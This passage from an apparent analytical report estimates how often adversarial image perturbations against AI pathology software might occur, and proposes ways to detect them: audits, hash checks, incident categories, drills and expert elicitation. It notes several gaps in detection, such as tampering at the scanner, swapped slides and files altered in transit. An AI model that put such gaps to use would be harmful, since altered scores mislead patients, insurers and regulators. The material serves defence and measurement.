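These calculations treat every laboratory-year as a separate test, but one attack could affect many laboratories at once. Suppose all 50 laboratories in the example receive the same product from one cloud platform, and an attacker who reached the platform would put a universal perturbation on everyone's images. For that kind of attack, there have been only four independent years. Even with perfect detection, the bound becomes 3/4, or 0.75 attacks a year at every laboratory, which is 50 times the original bound. An attack on 50 sites is easier to notice, since only one laboratory has to recognise it. If each site independently had a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be 99.5%. But if they all accepted the vendor's explanation that an update had gone wrong, the extra sites would add very little to the chance of detection.

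Attacks may also cluster within a laboratory. The Florida dermatologist in Finlayson's example performed thousands of needless procedures, so a dishonest provider may commit fraud every year while an honest one never does. It then makes more sense to count laboratories than years. If 20 laboratories each went ten years without an attack, up to about 14% of all laboratories could still be dishonest.

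The most informative years are those in which somebody could have gained from an attack. A year in which the software only helped the laboratory's own pathologists is weak evidence about what will happen once an insurer or a drug regulator relies on its scores. If only 20 of the 200 laboratory-years involved that kind of reliance, the bound for such laboratories is 0.15, assuming every attack would have been detected. Hundreds more laboratory-years of ordinary use would do little to improve that bound.

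Attackers also adapt. If a hospital blocks one method, some will give up and others will switch, so a count of past perturbations doesn't show what attackers will do after the hospital adds a new defence. MDCG says that for devices in general, the number of ordinary safety hazards stays fairly stable over time, but security can change rapidly as people discover new weaknesses and new ways to attack.

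AI agents like those in the MONAI Label case are one reason to expect such a change. If breaking in and computing a perturbation both get easier, data from earlier years become less informative. Suppose, for illustration, that the attack rate doubled every year during the four years of the example, with perfect detection and independent attacks. With no attacks recorded, the upper limit would be 0.032 for the final year's rate and 0.064 for the coming year's, compared with 0.015 under a constant rate. Easier attacks don't create a motive, however, and a new payment rule could raise the rate more abruptly than any drop in the effort required.

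### What an audit could add

Waiting for somebody to notice an attack leaves d unknown, but an audit can look for tampering directly. Suppose auditors choose 3,000 stored images at random, rescan the same glass slides and compare each pair using a method that always detects tampering. If they find no altered images, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the share of altered images at 3/3,000, or one in 1,000.

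This bound is a share of images, not a yearly rate, so a laboratory can use it as p in Raff and colleagues' rule that a robust model may lose at most pA in accuracy. With p at most 0.001 and an ordinary model that is 95% accurate, the laboratory could reject any robust model that is less accurate by more than about a tenth of a percentage point. If a malicious error did 100 times as much harm as an accidental one, the limit would be nearly ten percentage points, and the audit wouldn't be enough to decide whether to use a robust model.

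The assumption that the method never misses tampering is a strong one. Two scans of the same slide never match pixel for pixel, because focus and position vary and stains fade. A faint perturbation could be hard to distinguish from these differences. Auditors could measure how often their method misses tampering by having a colleague secretly add altered images to the sample. If the method caught all 60 planted images, then by the rule of three it would miss at most about 5% of similar ones. If it caught only half, the bound on altered images would double to one in 500.

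Auditors should rescan the slide on a different scanner, because a tampered scanner might add the same pattern both times. They would also need to check the file that the AI software read. This is usually a copy, and an attacker could alter it on its way to the software while leaving the archived file unchanged. Running the software on the new scan and comparing the two scores might reveal this, if the attack changed the score by more than ordinary rescanning does. No rescan would reveal a swapped glass slide or a tissue section chosen to favor a particular result.

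Sampling at random from all of a laboratory's images is also a poor way to find a few targeted attacks. In a laboratory with 100,000 images a year, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean 100 altered images. If someone had altered only 15, a random sample of 3,000 would have a 37% chance of including one or more of them. Sampling only from images that someone had reason to alter would work much better. In the earlier example of a liver-disease trial, a sponsor altered 15 of 200 follow-up images. Rescanning a random 50 of those 200 slides would have a 99% chance of including at least one altered image, and would take a sixtieth of the work.

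Choosing the laboratories matters as much as choosing the slides. Three thousand slides from one laboratory would give a poor national estimate if tampering were concentrated in a few others. If dishonest laboratories can decline to take part, the audit measures tampering only among the honest ones. An insurer could require audits as a condition of payment, and a regulator could require them in trials that use AI to score biopsies.

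### Checks on every file

Finlayson and colleagues propose storing a hash of each image at the scanner. The software could then compute its own hash of every image it receives and compare the two, which would check all images continuously instead of a sample. If a million images passed with no unexplained mismatch, the upper bound on the rate of alterations between scanner and software would be about three in a million. This is much tighter than an audit of 3,000 slides could achieve, and it needs no rescanning.

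The count would cover only that part of the route, so it would miss tampering at the scanner. Someone who can replace the stored codes could also hide a later change, so the laboratory would have to keep the codes where the people handling the images can't edit them. Compressing a file or converting it to another format changes its code too, so some mismatches would be harmless. The laboratory would need to log each of these changes and compute a new code afterwards, or staff would soon ignore the warnings.

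Some of this is already in European guidance. MDCG lists audit controls and the integrity of data in transit among the protections a device may need, and wants hospitals to be able to determine who changed what and when. MDCG (2025), which explains how the AI Act fits with device law, notes that the Act requires high-risk systems to log their behaviour throughout their life. For pathology, the most useful log would record the score from every run, the code of the image that produced it and who ordered any repeat. Unlike a hash, this log could also expose repeated scanning for a better score.

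### A category for suspicious results

Incident reports would be more informative if a laboratory could mark an event as "suspected altered input" instead of choosing between a wrong result and a computer-security problem. The form could include fields for whether the hash matched, whether a fresh scan gave a different score and whether anyone stood to gain. It shouldn't require proof of intent, because a laboratory will rarely have any.

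Regulators couldn't calculate a rate from a new category alone. They would also need to know how many laboratories use each product and for how long, and that information is missing even for ordinary use. They would have to estimate d too, perhaps through drills in which someone plants altered images in a test system without telling the staff which ones. If laboratories reported 2 of 20 planted images, the best estimate of d would be 10%, with a plausible range of about 1% to 32%. For the 200 laboratory-years in the example, the bound on the attack rate could then be anywhere from about 0.05 to 1.2 a year. A larger drill would narrow this range quickly, and planting 200 images is much easier than collecting data for another 200 laboratory-years.

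### Asking experts for numbers

No audit or drill can measure how often people will want a false result under payment rules that don't exist yet. Structured expert elicitation may be the best available method for estimating m and g.

The experts should be asked about things that someone could later observe, such as "Of 1,000 laboratories whose payments depend on an AI score, in how many will someone deliberately alter an image next year?" A question like "How serious is the threat?" would get only general impressions. Each expert would give a best guess and a range that they were 90% sure contained the answer. They would answer alone at first, then see one another's reasons and have a chance to revise. The panel should include fraud investigators, laboratory managers and trial auditors as well as AI researchers.

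Researchers could test the panel on questions with known answers, such as how many healthcare breaches a public register recorded in a given year. If the true answers fall inside an expert's 90% ranges only half the time, that expert is overconfident and their estimates should get less weight. But someone who is good at estimating common events may be poor at estimating an event that nobody has recorded.

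The experts should give separate estimates for each factor and each kind of laboratory. Two experts might put H at one in 10,000 laboratory-years, one because few people would try an attack and the other because pathologists would catch nearly every attempt. The first expert would have to revise the estimate if insurers began paying on AI scores, and the second would have to do so if laboratories let the software clear slides that no pathologist reads.
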